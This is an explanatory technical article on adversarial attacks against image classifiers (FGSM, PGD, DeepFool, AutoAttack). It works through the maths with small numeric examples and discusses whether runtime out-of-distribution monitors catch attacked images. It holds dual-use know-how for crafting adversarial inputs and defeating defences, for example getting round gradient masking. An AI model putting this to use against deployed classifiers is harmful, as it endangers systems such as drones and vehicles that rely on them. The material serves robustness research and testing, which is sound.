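# FGSM, PGD and DeepFool attacks on image classifiers, and whether out-of-distribution monitors catch them

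## Classifiers, adversarial inputs and runtime monitors

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes an image slightly so that the classifier assigns it to the wrong class. Three standard attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and DeepFool, compute the change from the classifier's own gradients. Researchers use them to measure how fragile a classifier is, and engineers also use them to test runtime monitors, which determine, while a system is running, whether its predictions should be trusted. Many of these monitors come from research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which aims to flag inputs that do not come from the distribution of the training data. An attacked image is an awkward case for such a monitor because it usually looks the same to a person as the original.

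### From pixels to a loss

A digital image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a dataset common in this research, holds small colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, cat, ship and so on). Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 so that it lies between 0 and 1. Here x denotes the whole list. A neural network f(x; θ) passes x through a series of layers. The layers' adjustable numbers, called weights, make up θ. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

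The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. With k classes and logits z(1) to z(k), the softmax confidence in class i is

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(k))].

Logits of 4, 2 and 1, for example, convert to confidences of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. A classifier that reports 84% confidence is not necessarily right 84% of the time. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023), a study of classifiers for an autonomous vessel, notes that this conversion is often badly calibrated and leads to overconfident predictions.

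Training needs a single number that measures how wrong the network is on an image whose true class y is known. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p(y). In the example above, the loss is 0.17 if the first class is the true one and 2.17 if the second is.

To reduce the loss L, a training program computes its gradient with respect to the weights, which is the rate at which L changes when each weight changes a little. It does this by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output backwards. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is that class's softmax confidence, minus one if the class is the true one, so the example gives −0.156, 0.114 and 0.042 when the first class is true. The program then works back through the layers. To reach the weights of an early layer, it has to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to the inputs of each later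 layer. The inputs of the first layer are the pixels, so one more application of the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓL. Computing ∇ₓL takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step on that image.

The loss depends on both the image x and the weights θ. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps them fixed and changes the pixels to raise it. For a small change δ, the new loss is roughly L(x) plus the sum, over all pixel values, of δᵢ times the i-th entry of the gradient with respect to x. In an image with 3,072 values, many tiny contributions can add up to a large change in the loss, which partly explains why a change nobody would notice can affect the output so much.

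Some theory supports that picture, though for idealised networks. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) studied networks with random weights, in effect untrained networks, and a single output whose sign is the prediction. They proved that a step along the input gradient flips the sign with probability approaching one as the network and its input grow, while the size of the step relative to the input shrinks towards zero.

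### Adversarial inputs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported "adversarial examples" in deep networks, and coined the term, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They picked an image and a wrong label, then searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output that label. Finding the exact minimum is generally too hard, so they used a standard optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label. For every network and sample they studied, they found an altered image that was hard to tell from the original and that the network misclassified.

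On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much Gaussian noise that a person could hardly read the digits, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about sixteen times smaller, by standard deviation, reduced its accuracy to zero. The difference comes mostly from the direction of the change, which the attack computes from the gradient.

An adversarial input is an image that someone has deliberately altered by a small amount to make a classifier err. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also defines it by its aim, as a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted change to a real one, with the goal of a wrong output. An image can therefore be adversarial even if the attack fails and the prediction stays correct. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that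 the classifier gets wrong, but studies differ on whether to count images it already got wrong before the attack. Suppose a classifier errs on 60 of 1,000 images before any attack, and the attack makes it err on 470 of the other 940. The success rate is 53% if the original 60 stay wrong and are counted, and 50% if they are excluded. The gap is larger for a classifier that makes more errors before the attack.

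"Small" needs a measure, which mathematicians call a norm. Let δ be the list of differences between the attacked image and the original.

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, max |δᵢ|.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attack may make, measured in the chosen norm. A common L∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, each value may change by up to 8, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A value of 250 may fall to 242 but can only rise to 255, because the result has to be a valid image.

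The L2 and L∞ norms can rank the same changes very differently. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by the full L∞ budget of 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a smaller L2 norm of 1, but the L∞ norm is also 1, about 32 times the budget. An ε is therefore hard to interpret without its norm. According to Montanari and Wu, experimental work often uses L∞, while earlier theoretical papers used L2. FGSM and PGD work within a fixed budget, whereas DeepFool searches for a change just large enough to alter the prediction.

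### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights and can compute ∇ₓL directly. The usual forms of FGSM, PGD and DeepFool assume white-box access. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights and can at most submit images and read the outputs.

Black-box attacks can work because adversarial inputs often carry over from one network to another. An attacker can train a substitute classifier, attack it with full access, and submit the results to the real target. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on MNIST with two small networks, neither of which made any errors on the original training images. Images altered to fool the larger network caused the smaller one to err 20.3% of the time, compared with only 6.6% in the other direction. Random noise of greater magnitude caused no errors in either network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial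 Examples* (2014) reports that classifiers with different architectures, or trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example. The MNIST figures suggest that the rate varies widely.

An attacker may know every weight of the classifier but nothing about the monitor that checks its predictions.

Attacks also differ in their goal. A targeted attack tries to make the classifier choose one particular wrong class. The 2013 search was targeted, and in one set of its results the classifier labelled every altered image "ostrich", whatever the image showed. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, which is easier. Tests of runtime monitors mostly use untargeted versions of FGSM, PGD and DeepFool.

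### What a runtime monitor does

If a delivery drone loses its ability to navigate over a city, it may come down on a busy road and kill someone, as *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) describes. An emergency landing system can photograph the ground and pick a safer spot, but it relies on a neural network to interpret the photograph, and the network can be wrong.

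*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) describes a drone landing system that uses a runtime monitor. Its network labels every pixel as road, building, tree, low vegetation and so on. The software then discards any spot too close to a road, car or building, and ranks the remaining candidates by hazard. The monitor checks them from least to most hazardous, and the drone goes to the first one it accepts. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone turns off its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The parachute is the fallback, which is what the system uses when it cannot trust the prediction. In other systems the fallback may be a human operator or a more cautious mode of driving.

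*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes the common design of the monitors that researchers usually test against adversarial inputs. Engineers fit the monitor on the same training data as the classifier. They have no examples of failures, so the monitor can only learn what normal inputs look like, which makes it a one-class classifier. At runtime, most such monitors score each new input and compare the score with a threshold to accept or reject the input.

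In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) describe a simple monitor for a camera system that finds the runway for a landing aircraft. They fitted a statistical distribution to each of four properties of the training images (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and marked off its extremes, for instance the outermost 1%. In operation, the monitor rejects an image if any of the four properties falls among the extremes. Most monitors for classifiers use richer data, such as the logits or the activity of the network's inner layers, but have the same parts.

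A strict threshold lets fewer errors through than a lax one, but it also rejects many correct predictions and makes the drone deploy its parachute when there is a suitable landing field below.

### How to measure a monitor

The counts below are invented. A classifier has made 120 predictions, 20 of them wrong, and a monitor has given each prediction a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The last two columns show the result if the monitor rejects every prediction in a given row and the rows above it.

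| Suspicion score | Wrong predictions | Correct predictions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 8 | 5 | 8/20 = 40% | 8/13 = 62% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 6 | 15 | 14/20 = 70% | 14/34 = 41% |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 5 | 20 | 19/20 = 95% | 19/59 = 32% |
| 0 to 0.3 | 1 | 60 | 20/20 = 100% | 20/120 = 17% |

The table counts wrong predictions as the cases the monitor should catch; a study of OOD detection would count unfamiliar inputs instead. Recall is the share of those cases that the monitor catches, and precision is the share of its rejections that were warranted. Lowering the threshold raises recall and, in this example, lowers precision. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, and some studies pick the threshold that maximizes it. Here that threshold is 0.6, where F1 is 0.52.

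AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random case the monitor should catch gets a more suspicious score than a random normal one. The table contains 20 × 100 = 2,000 such pairs. If a pair within the same row counts as half, the wrong prediction gets the more suspicious score in 1,685 of them, which gives an AUROC of 84%. A monitor that scores at random gets 50%, and one below 50% tends to give the cases it should catch less suspicious scores than normal ones.

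FPR95 is the share of abnormal inputs that a monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. A lower FPR95 is better. At that threshold, here 0.8, the monitor accepts 95 of the 100 correct predictions and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so its FPR95 is 60%. The same monitor can have an AUROC of 84%, which looks more reassuring.

Precision depends on how common the bad cases are. If there were 1,000 correct predictions instead of 100, spread over the rows in the same proportions, precision at a threshold of 0.6 would drop from 41% to under 7%, while recall, AUROC and FPR95 would not change. A test set that is half attacked images can therefore overstate a monitor's precision in settings where attacks are rarer.

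A monitor can also have high recall but add little safety. In the drone experiment, with clear images, the high-resolution check rejected 82% of the unsafe landing spots and about 11% of the safe ones. With motion blur, it rejected 94% of the unsafe spots but also half of the safe ones. Guerin and colleagues scored how much safer the final landing spot was with the monitor than without it, on a scale from −1 to 1. That gain fell from 0.144 with clear images to 0.026 with motion blur.

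Papers disagree about which class is positive, so the meaning of "false positive" varies. In the drone study, a positive is an unsafe spot, so a false positive is a safe spot that the monitor rejects, which is only a nuisance. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN monitor, treats in-distribution inputs as positive, so a false positive is an abnormal input that the monitor accepts, which is dangerous.

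FPR95 has the same ambiguity, because its value depends on which class is treated as positive. The definition above follows the ODIN paper. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) instead treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that raise a false alarm when the monitor catches 95% of the abnormal ones. On the invented counts, this gives a threshold of 0.3 and an FPR95 of 40%, while the ODIN definition gives 60% for the same monitor and scores. Becktor and colleagues found that papers switch between the two definitions without saying so, even when they cite one another. They proposed a subscript to distinguish the definitions, but *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses plain FPR, with in-distribution as the positive class.

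## One step or many steps within a fixed budget: FGSM and PGD

FGSM and PGD both search for a high-loss image within a fixed budget of the original. FGSM computes the gradient once and takes a single step to the edge of the budget. PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. FGSM needs little computation, and against a linear classifier no other change within the budget raises the loss more. Against a neural network, FGSM can miss errors that PGD finds.

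### How FGSM chooses its step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker wants the change δ that raises the loss most within an L∞ budget. A network's loss is too complicated to maximise exactly, so FGSM maximises its linear approximation, L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ, where gᵢ is the i-th entry of ∇ₓL.

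The attacker can't change L(x), so only the sum matters. An L∞ budget lets each δᵢ range from −ε to ε and puts no limit on the total, which means the attacker can choose each δᵢ without regard to the others. If gᵢ is positive, the term gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is largest at δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term equals ε|gᵢ|. The best change is therefore ε times the sign of the gradient, and the attacked image is

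x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The attacker then clips any value that has left the valid range of 0 to 1.

Suppose an image had only three values, the gradient of the loss were (0.5, −0.02, −0.1), and ε were 0.03. FGSM would change the values by +0.03, −0.03 and −0.03, raising the loss by approximately 0.03 × 0.62 = 0.0186. Changes proportional to the gradient, with the largest set to 0.03, would be +0.03, −0.0012 and −0.006, and would raise the loss by only about 0.0156. FGSM changes even a pixel value with hardly any effect on the loss by the full ε because the budget limits only the largest change.

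That follows from the choice of norm. An L2 budget limits the sum of the squared changes across all pixels, so the best step is proportional to the gradient itself, ε∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂.

### Why many tiny changes add up

The FGSM step raises the loss by approximately ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), which is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. This norm can grow with the number of pixel values, even though no pixel value changes by more than ε.

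Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The worst change within the budget moves the score by ε‖w‖₁, where w is the list of weights. If the n weights have an average size of m, this equals εmn.

For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, a budget of 8/255, and weights that all have magnitude 0.05, the score can move by 8/255 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.8. If the score is the difference between the logits of two classes, this is enough to cut a confidence of 99% to about 44%. Random noise that moves every value up or down by the same 8/255 mostly cancels out. It typically changes the score by about 0.09, which is smaller by a factor of √3,072, or about 55.

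For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the loss depends on the image only through this score, so FGSM is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and 99% of the attacked ones at ε = 0.25.

### The results from 2014

The same step also worked against undefended neural networks. The confidence column gives the average softmax confidence of the wrong predictions.

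| Classifier | Dataset | ε | Error on attacked images | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1, on rescaled pixel values | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout network is one in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

These budgets are not comparable with the 8/255 that later work on CIFAR-10 uses. The MNIST budget of 0.25 is about 64/255, eight times as large. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by noting that an MNIST pixel is in effect either ink or no ink, so people can still read the attacked digits easily. Their CIFAR-10 budget applies to pixel values they had rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. They also showed that GoogLeNet, a classifier for the photograph dataset ImageNet, changed its answer on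 a photograph at a much smaller ε of 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

### Does linearity explain the errors?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial inputs exist because deep networks behave almost linearly. Researchers had previously suspected that extreme nonlinearity was the cause. Engineers build networks from units that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, but many tiny changes to an input then add up and do the same damage as in a linear classifier.

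Their first evidence was that such a crude attack worked. They also moved one image along its FGSM direction and plotted the logits, which followed nearly straight lines. The image stayed misclassified over a wide range of ε, which suggested that adversarial inputs do not sit in small isolated pockets.

The explanation also accounts for why attacks carry over between classifiers. If different networks learn roughly the same linear function from the same data, one direction should push them all towards the same wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a maxout network on MNIST and gave the images to other classifiers. When both classifiers erred, a shallow softmax classifier chose the maxout network's wrong class 84.6% of the time, and a radial basis function (RBF) network did so 54.3% of the time. The RBF network's units respond only close to a learned point, so it behaves much less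 linearly. It erred on 55.4% of FGSM images, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity explanation directly. Many common networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. Their algorithm finds every region boundary on the straight line between two images. The line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many regions, although on a strict reading of the linearity explanation both images should lie in the same one. Boundaries were also usually more densely packed along this line than along a line in a random direction. In one set of normally trained networks, the median ratio of the two densities was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76.

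Sotoudeh and Thakur granted that crossing many boundaries would not matter much if the gradient stayed reasonably constant, which is all the explanation needs. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path to the attacked one and found an average difference of more than 250%.

This is strong evidence that networks are not close to linear over the distance FGSM travels. The gradient at the original image may still be useful, because FGSM only needs the loss to end up high enough for an error, even if the linear approximation predicted the wrong value.

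Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear regions along the same lines. The robust networks were therefore more linear, which also counts against blaming linearity itself. The formula ε‖g‖₁ suggests a reason, since a nearly linear function can withstand small changes if its slope is small. The size of the gradient may matter more than how straight the function is.

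### An example in which one step fails

Let u and v be the changes to two pixel values. Suppose that the margin for the true class, its logit minus the largest other logit, is

f(u, v) = 0.12 − u + 0.2v − 5uv.

The classifier is right while f is positive and wrong once f is negative. The attacker starts at (0, 0), where the margin is 0.12, and has a budget of ε = 0.2. Lowering the margin raises the loss, so each step goes against the sign of the slope. The slopes are

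- in u: −1 − 5v
- in v: 0.2 − 5u

At the start, the margin's derivatives with respect to u and v are −1 and 0.2. FGSM therefore raises u and lowers v by the full budget, arriving at (0.2, −0.2). The linear approximation predicts a margin of 0.12 − 0.2 − 0.04 = −0.12, which would be a misclassification. But it omits the last term, −5uv, which adds 0.2 at this point. The real margin is 0.08, so the attack fails.

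FGSM would have failed at any budget. It always moves to (ε, −ε), where the margin is 0.12 − 1.2ε + 5ε², which never falls below 0.048.

### PGD, step by step

PGD recomputes the slopes as it goes. In its usual L∞ form it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
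3. Project the result back into the budget. If a value is now more than ε away from the original, move it back to the nearest limit. Also clip it to the valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

As a formula, with Π for the projection, each round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ))).

PGD raises the loss, but it is called "descent" because this is the same as descending on the negative of the loss. FGSM is PGD with one step of size ε and no random start. For an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient instead of its sign, and the projection shrinks the change to length ε if it is longer.

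The table below follows PGD through the two-variable example, with a step of 0.05 and, to keep the numbers simple, no random start.

| Step | Slope in u | Slope in v | New (u, v) | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.2 | (0.05, −0.05) | 0.0725 |
| 2 | −0.75 | −0.05 | (0.10, 0) | 0.02 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.3 | (0.15, 0.05) | −0.0575 |
| 4 | −1.25 | −0.55 | (0.20, 0.10) | −0.16 |
| 5 | −1.5 | −0.8 | (0.20, 0.15) | −0.20 |
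| 6 | −1.75 | −0.8 | (0.20, 0.20) | −0.24 |

PGD's first step goes in the same direction as FGSM's but is a quarter as long, and it takes u to 0.05. The margin's slope in v is 0.2 − 5u, so lowering v reduces the margin only until u reaches 0.04, and PGD raises v from the second step on. In steps 5 and 6, the signed step would take u to 0.25, and the projection puts it back to 0.20.

The prediction is wrong from step 3 onwards, but PGD continues and makes the classifier favour the wrong class by more. This matters for monitors that rely on the classifier's confidence. In this example, PGD also finds the worst point within the budget. The margin is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, so its minimum must be at a corner of the square. PGD ends at one corner, and the other three have larger margins of 0.08, 0.08 and 0.56.

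PGD can also get stuck. From (−0.1, −0.1), the same procedure reaches (0, −0.2) after two steps. There the slope in u is zero and v is at its limit, so the margin stays at 0.08. Testers therefore often run PGD from several random starts and count the attack as successful if any run causes an error.

### Where PGD came from

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, had already described most of the procedure as the "basic iterative method". It takes the same signed steps and clips the result in the same way, but starts from the original image. They moved each pixel value by 1 per step on the 0 to 255 scale and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives ten steps for ε = 8. They mainly wanted to know whether attacks still work when the classifier receives images through a camera. They printed attacked images, photographed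 the printouts with a phone, and found that a large fraction still caused errors.

They also compared attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 classifier. FGSM halved its accuracy even at the smallest budget, ε = 2. Increasing the budget made little difference until ε = 32, after which accuracy slowly fell to almost zero at ε = 128. By then the noise had made the images unrecognisable to people too. The basic iterative method did better than FGSM for budgets below 48, with finer changes that left the content of the image intact.

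### The min-max formulation

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack. They also put attack and defence into a single formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Here S is the set of changes that the budget allows, θ is the network's weights, and E is the average over images x and their true classes y. The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the allowed change with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the defence, a search for weights that keep this highest loss low. Engineers approximate the outer minimisation with adversarial training, in which they attack the current batch of images at each training step and train the network on the attacked versions.

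If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no change within the budget can make the classifier err on it. PGD finds a point with a high loss, but the true maximum may be higher. A successful attack therefore proves that the classifier is vulnerable on an image, but an attack can fail even when some change within the budget would cause an error.

Mądry and colleagues argued that the gap is small in practice. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points within the budget would be, yet the final losses on each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would find much better points than PGD does, but added that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

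Their results also show how much testing with a weak attack can overstate a classifier's robustness. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD with a budget of 8/255, using seven steps of size 2/255, and then measured its accuracy under several white-box attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

A tester who used only FGSM would have overestimated this network's robust accuracy (its accuracy on attacked images) by ten percentage points. Restarts also affect the measured accuracy. At ε = 0.3, a defended MNIST network had an accuracy of 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under one run of PGD with 40 steps. PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts reduced it to 89.3%.

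The difference between FGSM and PGD is far larger for a network trained on FGSM images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network this way in 2014, and its error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets, networks trained this way learn to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces, but have no resistance to PGD and do poorly on ordinary images as well. At small budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same points as PGD, which made FGSM a reasonable attack to train against. The linear approximation seems to be poor further from the image.

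### AutoAttack

PGD requires choosing a step size, a number of steps and a loss function, and a poor choice can make a weak defence look strong. Croce and Hein (2020) set out to remove these choices in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

Researchers found that PGD's results depend heavily on the step size, and that the loss usually levels off after a few steps. A paper that reports 1,000 steps of PGD has therefore not necessarily tested its defence more rigorously than one that reports 50.

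The cross-entropy loss can leave PGD with no gradient to follow. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 100 leaves every prediction the same, but logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 400, 200 and 100, and single-precision arithmetic rounds the resulting confidences to exactly 1, 0 and 0. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits depend only on these confidences and the true class. When the first class is the true one, these derivatives are all zero, and so is the gradient with respect to the image. PGD steps along the sign of this gradient, which is also zero, so it doesn't move. Researchers call this gradient masking. The classifier is as vulnerable as before, but its gradient no longer helps find the images it gets wrong.

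Croce and Hein found that the gradient of a CIFAR-10 classifier by Atzmon and colleagues was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the classifier's logits by a constant before the attack made PGD much more effective.

Croce and Hein's version of PGD, Auto-PGD, starts with a large step of 2ε and measures progress at set checkpoints. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point. Each step also carries over part of the previous one. The user chooses only the number of steps.

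The other change is a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(true-class logit − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

For logits of 4, 2 and 1, with the first class true, the loss is −2/3. It is also −2/3 for logits of 400, 200 and 100, so rescaling the logits no longer affects it. The loss becomes positive when the classifier is wrong.

AutoAttack combines four attacks:

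- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, which it runs against nine wrong classes
- FAB, a white-box attack that searches for the smallest change that causes an error, as DeepFool does
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps the ones that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the classifier

An image counts as robust only if the classifier gets it right under all four.

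Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-randomized defended classifiers from recent papers. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases it was more than ten percentage points lower. Atzmon and colleagues' classifier got 79.67% of images right under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under the full AutoAttack set. In the worst case, a CIFAR-10 classifier with a reported robust accuracy of 31.4% got 89.48% of images right under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and none under the full set.

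By contrast, the accuracy under attack of a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD dropped only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The conjecture that PGD is close to the best gradient attack held up fairly well for networks trained against PGD, but it failed badly for several other defences, which had seemed robust largely because their authors tested them with weak attacks.

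### How robust defended classifiers are now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, as of April 2026.

| Classifier | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of network, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
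| Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best in 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Best in 2024, still first | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The undefended network classifies no images correctly under attack. The top network, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, is only about one percentage point less accurate than the undefended one on original images. Under AutoAttack, it still misclassifies 26% of all test images and 21% of those it got right before the attack.

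Progress on the leaderboard has stalled since 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the same network in first place. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counts 98 defended classifiers on the leaderboard, none of them published after 2024. Someone may have built a better classifier without submitting it.

Classifiers do much worse when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and images of the same size, the best network on RobustBench gets 75.22% of original images right and 42.66% under attack.

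Even these figures are upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites researchers to submit attacks designed for a particular defence, partly so that developers don't tune their defences to AutoAttack. One classifier had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack that worked around the gradient of an extra operation in its layers reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. Another classifier's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers tested it on attacked images made for a related network.

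The figures also apply only to the stated budget. Mądry and colleagues tested their defended MNIST network with larger changes than those used in training, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3.

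## The shortest way across the decision boundary: DeepFool

DeepFool looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier switch to another class. Unlike FGSM and PGD, it has no budget limiting the size of that change. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced it in *DeepFool* mainly as a way to measure, since the length of the change estimates how far an image lies from the decision boundary, the set of images on which the two highest logits tie.

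### The exact answer for two classes

A two-class linear classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of each pixel value times its weight. It predicts one class when f is positive and the other when f is negative. Adding a change δ to the image changes the score to f(x) + w·δ, so the attacker reaches the boundary, where the score is zero, when w·δ = −f(x).

Many changes satisfy this equation. A change of a given length moves the score furthest if it points along w, and it then moves the score by ‖w‖₂ times its length. No change shorter than

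|f(x)| / ‖w‖₂

can therefore reach the boundary, and the change that reaches it at exactly this length is

δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂².

The boundary of a linear classifier is flat, so the smallest change that reaches it moves the image perpendicularly onto it. This is called an orthogonal projection. For example, if the weights are w = (3, 4) and the image's score is 10, then ‖w‖₂ is 5, the distance to the boundary is 10/5 = 2, and the change is (−1.2, −1.6).

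Multiplying the score by 100 also multiplies ‖w‖₂ by 100, so the distance stays the same. Inflated logits can leave PGD with a gradient of zero, but they do not stop DeepFool, because it works from the logits rather than the cross-entropy loss.

### More than two classes

With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary with the predicted one. The attacker computes the distance to each boundary and crosses the nearest. For a rival class k, let f′ₖ be its logit minus the predicted class's logit, and let w′ₖ be the gradient of that difference with respect to the image. The distance to the boundary with class k is |f′ₖ| / ‖w′ₖ‖₂.

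The nearest boundary is not always the one with the class that has the second-highest logit. If the logits are 4, 2 and 1, the gaps between the first and the other two are 2 and 3. If the corresponding gradient differences have lengths of 2 and 6, the distances to the boundaries are 2/2 = 1 and 3/6 = 0.5, so the boundary with the third class is nearest.

### From a linear classifier to a network

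A network's boundaries are curved, so DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation and updates the approximation after each step:

1. Compute all the logits at the current image, and the gradient of each with respect to the pixels.
2. Estimate the distance to each rival class with the formula above.
3. Move the image to the nearest estimated boundary.
4. If the classifier still predicts the original class, repeat from step 1.
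5. Add up all the steps and multiply the total by 1.02.

The iterations often converge on the boundary without crossing it, so step 5 adds a 2% overshoot to push the image across. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three iterations were usually enough.

For two classes, this is Newton's method for finding where a function of many variables equals zero. DeepFool needs no step size because the current score and gradient determine how far each step goes.

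"Original class" here means the class the classifier predicted before the attack, even if that prediction was wrong. DeepFool may therefore move a misclassified image into its correct class. A tester who wants wrong predictions should attack only images that the classifier gets right, or check every result against the true class.

DeepFool also has an L∞ version, which divides the logit gap by the L1 norm of w′ₖ and changes every pixel value by the result, in the direction given by the sign of the corresponding entry of w′ₖ. Each step looks like an FGSM step, but DeepFool computes the step size from the logits. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, note that DeepFool cannot target a particular wrong class. Their software lets the user limit how many classes it checks, which saves time on datasets with many classes.

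### The two-variable example again

The margin in the earlier example was f(u, v) = 0.12 − u + 0.2v − 5uv, and the attacker started at (0, 0). The gradient there is (−1, 0.2), so ‖∇f‖₂² is 1.04. DeepFool's first step is −0.12/1.04 × (−1, 0.2), or about (0.115, −0.023).

| Stage | Slopes used | (u, v) | Margin | L2 distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0, 0) | 0.12 | 0 |
| Step 1 | (−1, 0.2) | (0.115, −0.023) | 0.013 | 0.118 |
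| Step 2 | (−0.885, −0.377) | (0.128, −0.018) | −0.0003 | 0.129 |
| Overshoot | – | (0.131, −0.018) | −0.0025 | 0.132 |

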